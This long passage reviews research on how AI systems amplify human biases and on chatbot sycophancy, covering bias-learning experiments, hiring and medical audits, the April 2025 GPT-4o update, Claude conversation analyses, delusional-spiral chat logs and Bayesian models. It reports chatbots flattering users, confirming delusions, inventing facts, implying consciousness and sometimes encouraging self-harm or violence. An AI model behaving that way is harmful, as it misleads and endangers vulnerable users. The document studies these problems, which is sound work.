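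Next, fifty new people did the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad. They then judged 300 more sets. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed. More importantly, their first answers also shifted toward "sad". On average they called 56.3% of the sets sad, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They could not have been copying, because they gave these answers before seeing the network's. They had learned either to see the faces as sadder or to guess "sad" when unsure.

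These people leaned slightly toward "sad" when they began practising alone, but the bias soon disappeared, and none was measurable when they first encountered the network. So the network brought back a larger version of an error that people had been correcting by themselves.

### Other people as the source

Glickman and Sharot also repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied 100 sets of faces with the first group's answers, then judged ten new sets alone. They called 54.8% of the new sets sad, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. When another fifty people worked with these answers, their own judgements hardly changed.

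In two further versions, the researchers told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that human answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | Rise in "sad" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 |

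The last column compares the answers people gave before seeing their partner's with the answers the same people gave when working alone. The 0.9 could easily be due to chance. People switched roughly two or three times as often when they believed their partner was an AI, but their own judgement depended more on where the partner's answers really came from. The human answers were less lopsided than the network's, and probably less consistent, so there was less of a pattern to learn from them.

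In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, an AI label hardly changed the effect of flattery. Perhaps people expect a computer to be better than they are at averaging twelve faces in half a second, but not at judging how they treated a friend.

### Why noise makes a small bias grow

The network turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one because the human answers were inconsistent as well as biased. Only 63% were correct. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on other sets of answers, some of them artificial.

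| Answers used for training | Correct | Bias in the answers (points) | Bias of the network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The bottom row is the easiest to explain. If the answers are random, the faces are no help in predicting them, and all the network can learn is that 53% of the answers are "sad". Saying "sad" every time will match 53% of them. Saying "sad" at random 53% of the time, as the training answers do, will match only

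0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.502

or about 50%. Since training rewards the network for matching as many answers as possible, it ends up always saying "sad". Half of the sets are happy, so its bias is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 50 points. With nearly perfect answers, by contrast, the network does best by relying on the faces, and a small lean in the data stays small.

The participants' real answers fell between these extremes. In an invented example, 35 of 100 sets look clearly happy, 35 look clearly sad and 30 are hard to tell. People call 12 of the happy sets, 24 of the sad ones and 17 of the unclear ones "sad", for a total of 53. A network that always gives people's most common answer for each type calls none of the happy sets "sad" but all of the sad and unclear ones, for a total of 65. The real network did not follow this pattern exactly, as only 66% of its answers were correct, but the example shows how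 people's slight lean towards one answer on hard cases can become the answer a network always gives.

This kind of amplification comes from always giving the most likely answer. A system that gave the percentage instead ("53% of people would call this sad") would reproduce the bias without magnifying it. People's ratings of chatbot answers and their clicks on posts are also noisy, so training on either could magnify a small shared preference in much the same way.

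Something similar may explain an earlier result cited in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency departments. When researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the model made the patient Black 97% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, but a model that always chose the most typical patient would exaggerate that difference by making nearly every patient Black. A medical student who learned from such cases might overlook the disease in patients who aren't Black.

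### Accurate systems and skewed pictures

People also learn from an accurate system. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked in turn with three simple programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors in both directions. As before, participants gave their own estimate first.

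People's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with the accurate program. After they worked with the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. Other groups each used only one program, for longer. The accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points, and the biased one left estimates 5.0 points too high. People absorbed only a fraction of the 25-point bias, but they underestimated its influence, saying that the accurate program had affected them more when the two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures.

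Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They requested photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44% of such jobs. Participants looked at six faces (one man and one woman from each of three groups, white, Asian and Black) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A comparison group looked at abstract patterns instead, and its figure stayed about the same, going from 28.4% to 27.3%.

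The shift is notable because participants saw each set of three pictures for only a second and a half. But no group in the experiment saw pictures of managers from another source, such as company websites or a photo library. Those pictures might also show mostly white men, so the result does not establish that the image generator made people more biased than other pictures of managers would have.

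### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

In the experiment with faces, people could still see the network's answers after each of their own. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what people do once the help stops. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of them, samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative, while the others had the opposite rule. Some participants also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

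People could see the correct answer for themselves, and those without the AI misjudged only about 6% of these samples. In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35%. When the recommendations stopped, their error rate fell to 18%, compared with 5% among people who had never had them. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33%. People who had used the AI were also more likely to classify samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its mistake, even though it had given no advice about those samples.

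Practising without the AI did not protect people from its errors. In the experiment with 197 people, half did the task alone first and got 7% of the difficult samples wrong. When they then saw the AI's recommendations, their error rate rose to 37%. Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not reliably help either, since about 81% of the participants in this experiment said they had noticed some.

Vicente and Matute's evidence does not establish the long-term influence they describe. People did the task without help straight after doing it with help, so the experiments cannot show whether the habit would last until the next day. The researchers also invented the AI's error, which people do not tend to make on their own. The results therefore support the last step of Glickman and Sharot's loop, in which people learn from a biased system, but not the step in which a system magnifies a human bias.

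### Stereotypes in advice about people

If people learn from whatever advice a system gives them, advice that contradicts a stereotype should weaken it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly they associated it with men or with women. The researchers measured each participant's stereotyping as the average score of the traits they chose for men minus the average for those they chose for women.

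Participants first judged 24 faces alone, and every group showed some stereotyping. They then judged 24 new faces with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was a pair of highlighted traits in two of the experiments, and a short description that GPT-3.5 had written around traits the researchers supplied in the other two. When the advice followed gender stereotypes, participants stereotyped more than they had alone. When it contradicted them, participants reversed their usual pattern, giving men more of the "female" traits and women more of the "male" ones.

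Advice that contradicted stereotypes had less influence than stereotyped advice, though the difference was clear only when the advice came without an explanation. Allan and colleagues measured the stereotyping in participants' choices as a share of that in the advice. When the advice only highlighted traits, the shares in the two experiments were 37% and 46% for stereotyped advice, and 21% and 29% for advice that contradicted stereotypes. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, the difference was smaller (51% against 45%, and 51% against 40%) and could be due to chance. Participants mainly resisted advice that gave men "female" traits. They accepted "male" traits for women as readily as "female" ones.

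In Allan and colleagues' experiments, the advice was on the screen while participants made their choices, so some may have clicked on the suggested answer without changing their impression of the face. Glickman and Sharot's design, in which people answered first, is better evidence that judgement itself changed. Allan and colleagues' results still show that the direction of a system's bias strongly affects users' choices, and that users' existing stereotypes do not automatically override it.

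In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found the same thing when people chose job candidates. Their 528 participants read five CVs for a post and picked three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group. The AI's recommendations were simulated, but the "moderate" level of bias came from tests of three real language models.

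For well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose more white candidates than others in 49% of cases. That figure rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured white candidates and fell to 25% when it favoured the other group to the same degree. When the AI recommended only white candidates, the figure reached 90%. These percentages make the effect look larger than it was, because anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. Even at 90%, white candidates received only about 63% of the interviews.

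Participants followed the advice about equally in both directions, which suggests they were adopting the AI's bias rather than using the advice to support their own. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor did not ignore them.

### Hiring, medicine and investment

Experienced recruiters using a real system did better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggests 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters can look through the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. They do not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

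Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who made it onto a list by the share of available men who did, so a score of 1 means equal treatment. When recruiters looked at the software's suggestions for a vacancy, the top of its list scored 0.71 and the candidates they went on to contact scored 0.85. When recruiters skipped the suggestions, the candidates they contacted scored 0.81. The software's choices were therefore the least balanced, but recruiters who looked at them contacted the most balanced group, mainly because of the candidates they found afterwards in their own searches.

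The software may not have magnified the recruiters' bias. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the fair comparison is with the recruiters' choices at that time, which may have been just as unbalanced. A score below 1 could also partly reflect the jobs on offer, since the comparison includes every available CV, even those of people unsuited to the post. Nor does the study prove that seeing the list made recruiters' choices fairer, because they decided when to look at the suggestions and may have done so more often for some kinds of vacancies than for others.

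Language models sometimes favour women over men in hiring, the reverse of the older human preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit by Wang and colleagues in which seven of ten models were biased against male candidates in at least one industry. Other audits also found that models favoured women, although the direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task and the job advertisement. Bias against men is hard to explain as a simple copy of past hiring. Perhaps developers' efforts to prevent discrimination against women have overcorrected in some models, but the audits did not test that.

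In medicine, the recent evidence comes mostly from what models write. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* tested ten models, mainly on invented cases. It also used real, anonymised case reports, and ChatGPT-4o's clinical recommendations for these changed significantly when the researchers altered only the patient's demographic labels. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Such advice could lead a doctor to undertreat a patient, but neither study measured whether doctors would follow it. The studies also did not compare the models with the medical writing they had learned from, so they cannot show whether the models magnified a bias or only repeated it.

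The same gap affects the evidence on investment advice. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The models put more than 93% into American shares, compared with 59% in a fund that tracks stock markets worldwide. They put up to 28% into three shares that had recently been among the most heavily traded, compared with 9% in the fund. More than half the money went into individual shares or funds whose managers pick investments, which tend to be riskier or more expensive than a fund that follows the whole market.

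Winder and colleagues argue that the models reproduce the mistakes of human investors, who also favour familiar companies and chase trends. That is plausible, since financial news covers large American firms so heavily. But they compared the advice with an index fund, not with what ordinary investors buy. If those investors hold even more American shares, the advice could make their portfolios more balanced. The sum to invest was also given in dollars, which may have implied an American customer. Over the next 18 months, the suggestions from ChatGPT and Gemini did about as well as the fund after adjusting for risk, though a boom in technology shares helped them.

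Users could remove some of the bias by changing their prompts. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as a lack of diversification, it no longer favoured heavily traded shares more than the fund did, and it recommended far fewer actively managed investments. But it still put about 80% into American shares.

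## What has been seen in real conversations?

The longest of the chatbot experiments ran for three weeks, and the researchers decided who used which chatbot. In everyday use, people talk to commercial chatbots for months about whatever is on their minds. Records of these conversations show what the chatbots said and sometimes what users did next. But they include no comparison group of similar people who didn't use the chatbot, so they are weak evidence about the chatbot's effects.

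### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT much more flattering with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

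Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal,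 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report results from removing one change at a time, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial recorded ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, none of which would show that someone had followed bad advice a week later.

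This is good evidence that changes in training can make a real product more sycophantic within days, because the model changed while its users stayed largely the same. But OpenAI published no measurements of how the update affected people's beliefs.

Restoring the old version did not make GPT-4o neutral, since Ibrahim and colleagues later had to remove validation from its replies. Some users became attached to it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying subscribers who objected. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them preferred GPT-4o and needed more time to switch. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though that is still many people because ChatGPT has hundreds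 of millions of users.

### Users who noticed the flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum talked about sycophancy. They searched for 73 related words and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025.

Many users recognised flattery from stock phrases, such as praise for an ordinary question. Others tested for it. One person using ChatGPT to plan a startup gave it deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Users also asked the same question in different ways, or compared the answer with one from Claude, Gemini or a search engine.

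Most of these tests require the user to know something about the subject already or have another source to check. This may be why people in the experiments on personal disputes missed the flattery. A business plan with an obvious flaw makes a better test than a quarrel that only the user has described.

Opinions of sycophancy were mixed. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about it and 10.0% positive, but these figures are very rough because they come from counting words on a list. One user had worked on a project because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation after learning that the praise meant little. Others said that validation had helped them through trauma or isolation, and a user who worked in mental health defended how GPT-4o encouraged people.

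These accounts come from people who noticed the flattery or heard others complain about it. People who believed the compliments would have had little reason to complain. Users may also misremember how a model changed. One recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in April 2025 and became too agreeable after May, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. That user may have confused the dates or found the later versions flattering too.

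### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Because the sample was random, it includes users who noticed no problem. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group.

They used one Claude model to discard conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one to rate the rest. The ratings included "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to distort what the user believes about the world. To protect users' privacy, they used software that grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. The frequencies in the table come from a summary by Anthropic.

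| Level | What the chatbot does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor error uncorrected | About 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information | About 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or gives fabricated information | About 1 in 1,300 |

The severe rate counts made-up information as well as delusions. But such fabrication was rare across the moderate and severe levels, where sycophantic validation was the most common problem. In one group of severe cases, users described coincidences and technical glitches as proof that people were watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". The conversations usually escalated as users asked for confirmation and then built on it.

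Distortions were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. The rating model could judge only whether Claude had been more certain than the user's account justified. It could not check, for example, whether a user's partner really was manipulative.

The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that the human did not rate severe.

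About 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. This was about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some users said that Claude had opened their eyes, and others ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The true figure could be higher, since people may act on a belief without returning to say so. But a user who already held the belief and was glad to have it confirmed might look the same in a single transcript, so the figure doesn't show how many people Claude persuaded.

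Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a former partner a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One possible reason is that users can quickly learn from an angry reply that sending a message was a mistake, but may go on thinking of a false belief as a discovery.

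Moderate and severe cases became more common in these rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. Yet Anthropic says newer Claude models have been less sycophantic than older ones. Both could be true if different people began leaving ratings, or if users became more willing to discuss personal problems, but the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

### Logs from people who developed delusions

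The Claude study looked at conversations one at a time, so it could not follow a person over weeks. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had longer records, totaling 391,562 messages, but from only 19 people. Some had answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers could not identify the model that nine participants used.

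About half of the participants had developed baseless scientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. About half discussed whether the AI was conscious. One participant had started by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a living version of a character, and another died by suicide.

The researchers drew up 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might do, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 judgements, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot treated the user or their ideas as very important. It told one person that their insight was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot implied that it was conscious or had feelings.

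The paper reports in one place that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in another that more than 70% did. Either figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted summarising what the user had said as a sign of sycophancy, though good listeners also do this. They did not apply the labels to logs from people without delusions, so nobody knows how much lower the figure would be in ordinary conversations. They also excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. This makes sense for describing what conversations involving delusions contain, but it means the study cannot show which features lead to delusions.

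When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Affection from the chatbot may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to express affection.

Some replies encouraged people to harm themselves or others. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested sources of help after 56% of them, but encouraged or assisted it after about 10%. Another 82 messages were about violence toward others, and the paper's chart shows that the chatbot encouraged the user after a third of them. The paper's text puts that figure at 17%, but the chart gives 17% as the share of cases where the chatbot discouraged violence. The samples are small and come from people selected because something had gone badly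 wrong, so they do not show how chatbots usually respond to someone in crisis.

### A loop between user and chatbot

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) offer a clinical account of how such conversations might develop. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The researchers propose that a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it and the user becomes surer. The user then expresses the suspicion more strongly, and the chatbot's replies shift further because they are based on the conversation so far. A user who comes to rely on the chatbot may also see less of people who would disagree.

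Two of the authors had seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania. According to the account, such patients may be at greater risk, partly because people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely. But the loop might also affect healthy users in milder ways, and a formal model suggests that even an ideal reasoner could be caught in one.

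Dohnány and colleagues illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, with instructions that set how paranoid the user was and whether the chatbot was inquisitive or reinforced paranoia. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. The researchers call much of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common such loops are.

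Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the logs of the same 19 people. They tested whether a delusional message from one side helped to predict delusional messages from the other, beyond what each side's own earlier messages predicted. In their statistical model, each delusional message adds to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a later message will be delusional, and the effect fades:

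increase in log-odds = β × 2^(−t/h)

β is the strength of the influence, t is the number of turns the person or chatbot being influenced has taken since, and h is the number of turns the effect takes to halve. The last two columns show the formula's results for a single message, using the average estimates.

| Influence | β | h | Odds on the next turn | Odds on the third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
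| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but almost none by the third. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and faded more slowly, but had also nearly disappeared by the third turn. These effects add up when delusional messages come close together. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users.

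With these accumulated effects included, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, roughly tripling the odds on average. If this is right, a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to continue even when the user's latest message doesn't prompt it to. Teaching it not to copy the user would then solve only part of the problem, because it would also need to be able to retract what it had said.

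The model predicted the messages much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation. A sleepless night, for example, could make a user's messages steadily more delusional while the chatbot followed along. Labelling errors make such explanations harder to rule out. The software missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages, and a chatbot's reply to a missed message could help predict the user's next one without having influenced it. The researchers measured what people wrote, which may not reflect how firmly they believed it.

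Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving people at risk of delusions either a validating or a challenging chatbot, but Mehta and colleagues point out that provoking delusions on purpose would be unethical.

### Patients, lawsuits and the number of people affected

Doctors have described individual patients. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) reported on a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have played a harmful part. These reports show that chatbots can feature in serious illness, but they are weaker evidence that the patients would have stayed well without them, because people have long worked the technology around them into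 their delusions. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

Some cases have reached the courts. In Britain in 2023, prosecutors argued that a Replika chatbot had encouraged a man who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. In November 2025, two American legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The lawsuits are one side's allegations and the letter was a demand for action, so neither is independent evidence that the chatbots caused these harms.

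Even if such harm is rare, it could affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found for Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion. But several of those conversations might involve the same person, and other chatbots may have higher or lower rates.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency, such as psychosis or mania, in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them would presumably have been unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have been using it to look for help. But if it made matters worse for one in a hundred of them, that would be about 5,600 people in a week.

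## Can agreement mislead someone who reasons well?

It is natural to suppose that a careful thinker would be safe from the loops in those chat logs. Researchers have examined this with mathematical models of an ideal reasoner, an imaginary person who always weighs evidence correctly. Such a person follows Bayes' rule. To compare two explanations, A and B, they multiply the odds they started with by how much likelier the new evidence is under A than under B:

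new odds = old odds × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

In two of the models, a chatbot can make even this person nearly certain of something false. In the third, the person accounts for the flattery and still learns from the advice. The math is correct in all three, so the results differ because of the assumptions about what the person knows about the chatbot.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

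Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a way of choosing examples. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. They guess that the numbers rise by 2, but the rule allows any three even numbers. They tell a chatbot their guess, and it offers 8-10-12. That triple follows the real rule, but the chatbot picked it to fit the guess.

If d₀ is what the person had already seen, d₁ is the new example and h is any possible rule, the person updates their belief by

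p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The more strongly a rule predicted the new example, the more the person believes that rule. This calculation is correct if the chatbot draws its examples from the real rule, and enough examples will make the person certain of that rule. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from p(d | h*), where h* is the guess the person has just stated. The person doesn't know this and does the same calculation.

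Suppose, for illustration, that 100 triples fit the rule "even numbers", 10 of those also fit "rises by 2", and each rule makes all its triples equally likely. A triple such as 8-10-12 then has a probability of 1/10 under "rises by 2" and 1/100 under "even numbers", so each such triple multiplies the odds of "rises by 2" by 10. Someone who starts out thinking the two rules equally likely needs to see only two such triples to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the wrong rule, or about 99% certainty.

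The person is mistaken about how the chatbot chose the triples, though their arithmetic is correct and the chatbot has said nothing false. If they knew that the chatbot would show them a triple rising by 2 whichever rule was true, they would treat that triple as equally likely under both rules, and their odds would stay at 1 to 1.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, across many people, a chatbot like this leaves the average belief exactly where it was:

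average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Suppose 200 people think the two rules equally likely, and half state each one. The 100 who say "rises by 2", which is the wrong rule, all see a triple that fits it and become 91% sure of it. Of the 100 who say "even numbers", 10 see a triple that rises by 2 and also become 91% sure of the wrong rule, while the other 90 see one that doesn't and reject that rule. In total, 110 people are 91% sure of the wrong rule and 90 have rejected it, so the average belief in it is still 50%. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses, only about 20 of the 200 would have seen a triple that rises by 2, and the average would have fallen to 9%.

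The group has learned nothing on average, but most of its members are more certain than before. If they kept going, about half would become certain of the wrong rule.

The proof assumes that people name each rule in proportion to their confidence in it, so someone who is 60% sure of a rule names it 60% of the time. Many people would instead always name the rule they think most likely. If everyone were 60% sure of "rises by 2" and named it, one confirming triple would raise their confidence to 94%, and the average belief would move away from the truth. If everyone favoured the right rule, they would see ordinary examples of it and learn as fast as they would from an unbiased chatbot. Agreement is therefore most harmful where a mistake is already common.

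### The number game with a chatbot

The example comes from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which 29 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them by proposing triples of their own. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it. Participants who more often tried triples that didn't fit their own guess tended to find the rule sooner.

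Proposing triples that fit one's guess can be sensible. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Klayman and Ha (1987) showing that it is an efficient way to search for something rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, as "rises by 2" is, because every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule.

In Batista and Griffiths' version, the real rule was "even numbers", and GPT-5.1 supplied the triples instead of the participants. The 557 participants played three rounds, and in each they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers randomly assigned them to a default chatbot, to one instructed to confirm or contradict their stated rule, or to one that showed triples from a fixed random list. The confirming and contradicting triples also had to obey the real rule. The last column below shows the change in confidence from the first round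 to the third.

| Triples shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, instructed to praise participants' thinking but not told which triples to show, led 11.8% of people to the rule.

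People did much better with random triples than with the default chatbot, and this is the clearest result. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that contradicting triples would help more than confirming ones, but the 5.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Contradiction may have helped less than randomness because a triple such as 2-8-14 breaks "rises by 2" but still fits "rises by equal steps". The model also implies that people learn from examples chosen without regard to their guess, which differ from examples chosen to oppose it.

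The researchers describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference in discovery rates below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is wide when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%.

Uneven drop-out also complicates the comparison. Among people who saw random triples, 16.1% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. If the most confused people left, the discovery rate for random triples is too high. But even if 16% of that group had left without naming a rule and none of them would have found it, the rate would still be about 25%, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

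The confidence figures are harder to interpret because they compare people's confidence in their first rule with their confidence in their last, which may have been a different rule. An ideal reasoner who saw random even numbers would have grown more confident as the triples kept fitting the real rule. Instead, people's confidence fell by 57 points on average, and about 70% never found the rule, so more people seem to have become unsure from the random triples than learned the rule from them. Being unsure is still better than being confident in a wrong rule. Among those who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones.

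Wason's participants chose their own triples, but participants in this experiment did not. People who choose their own tend to pick triples that fit their guess, so they might have done no better than the default chatbot's users. The experiment shows that the chatbot withheld useful evidence, but not that people did worse with the chatbot than they would have without one. The game also took about five minutes and concerned a question participants had no personal stake in.

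### A hundred rounds about vaccines

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations. Their user, another ideal reasoner, considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation the true answer is "safe", and the user initially gives it a 50% probability.

In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to their current confidence in that answer. The chatbot then receives two new facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true answer, and tells the user about one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, inventing one if necessary. The user then updates their belief before the next round.

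Chandra and colleagues also tried a sycophantic chatbot that could choose between the two facts but not invent any. The percentages below follow from their settings.

| Chatbot | Supports "dangerous" when the user says so | Supports "safe" when the user says so |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 84% |
| Sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 100% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of two facts favours the wrong answer, or 1 − 0.6². A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies their odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 with every reply. Twelve more replies in favour of "dangerous" than "safe" are enough to take them from 50% to more than 99%.

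A spiral can start by chance. The user says "dangerous" in an early round, and the chatbot supports it. The user is then more likely to say it again, which brings more support. The chatbot only backs whatever the user said last, with no aim of convincing them of anything.

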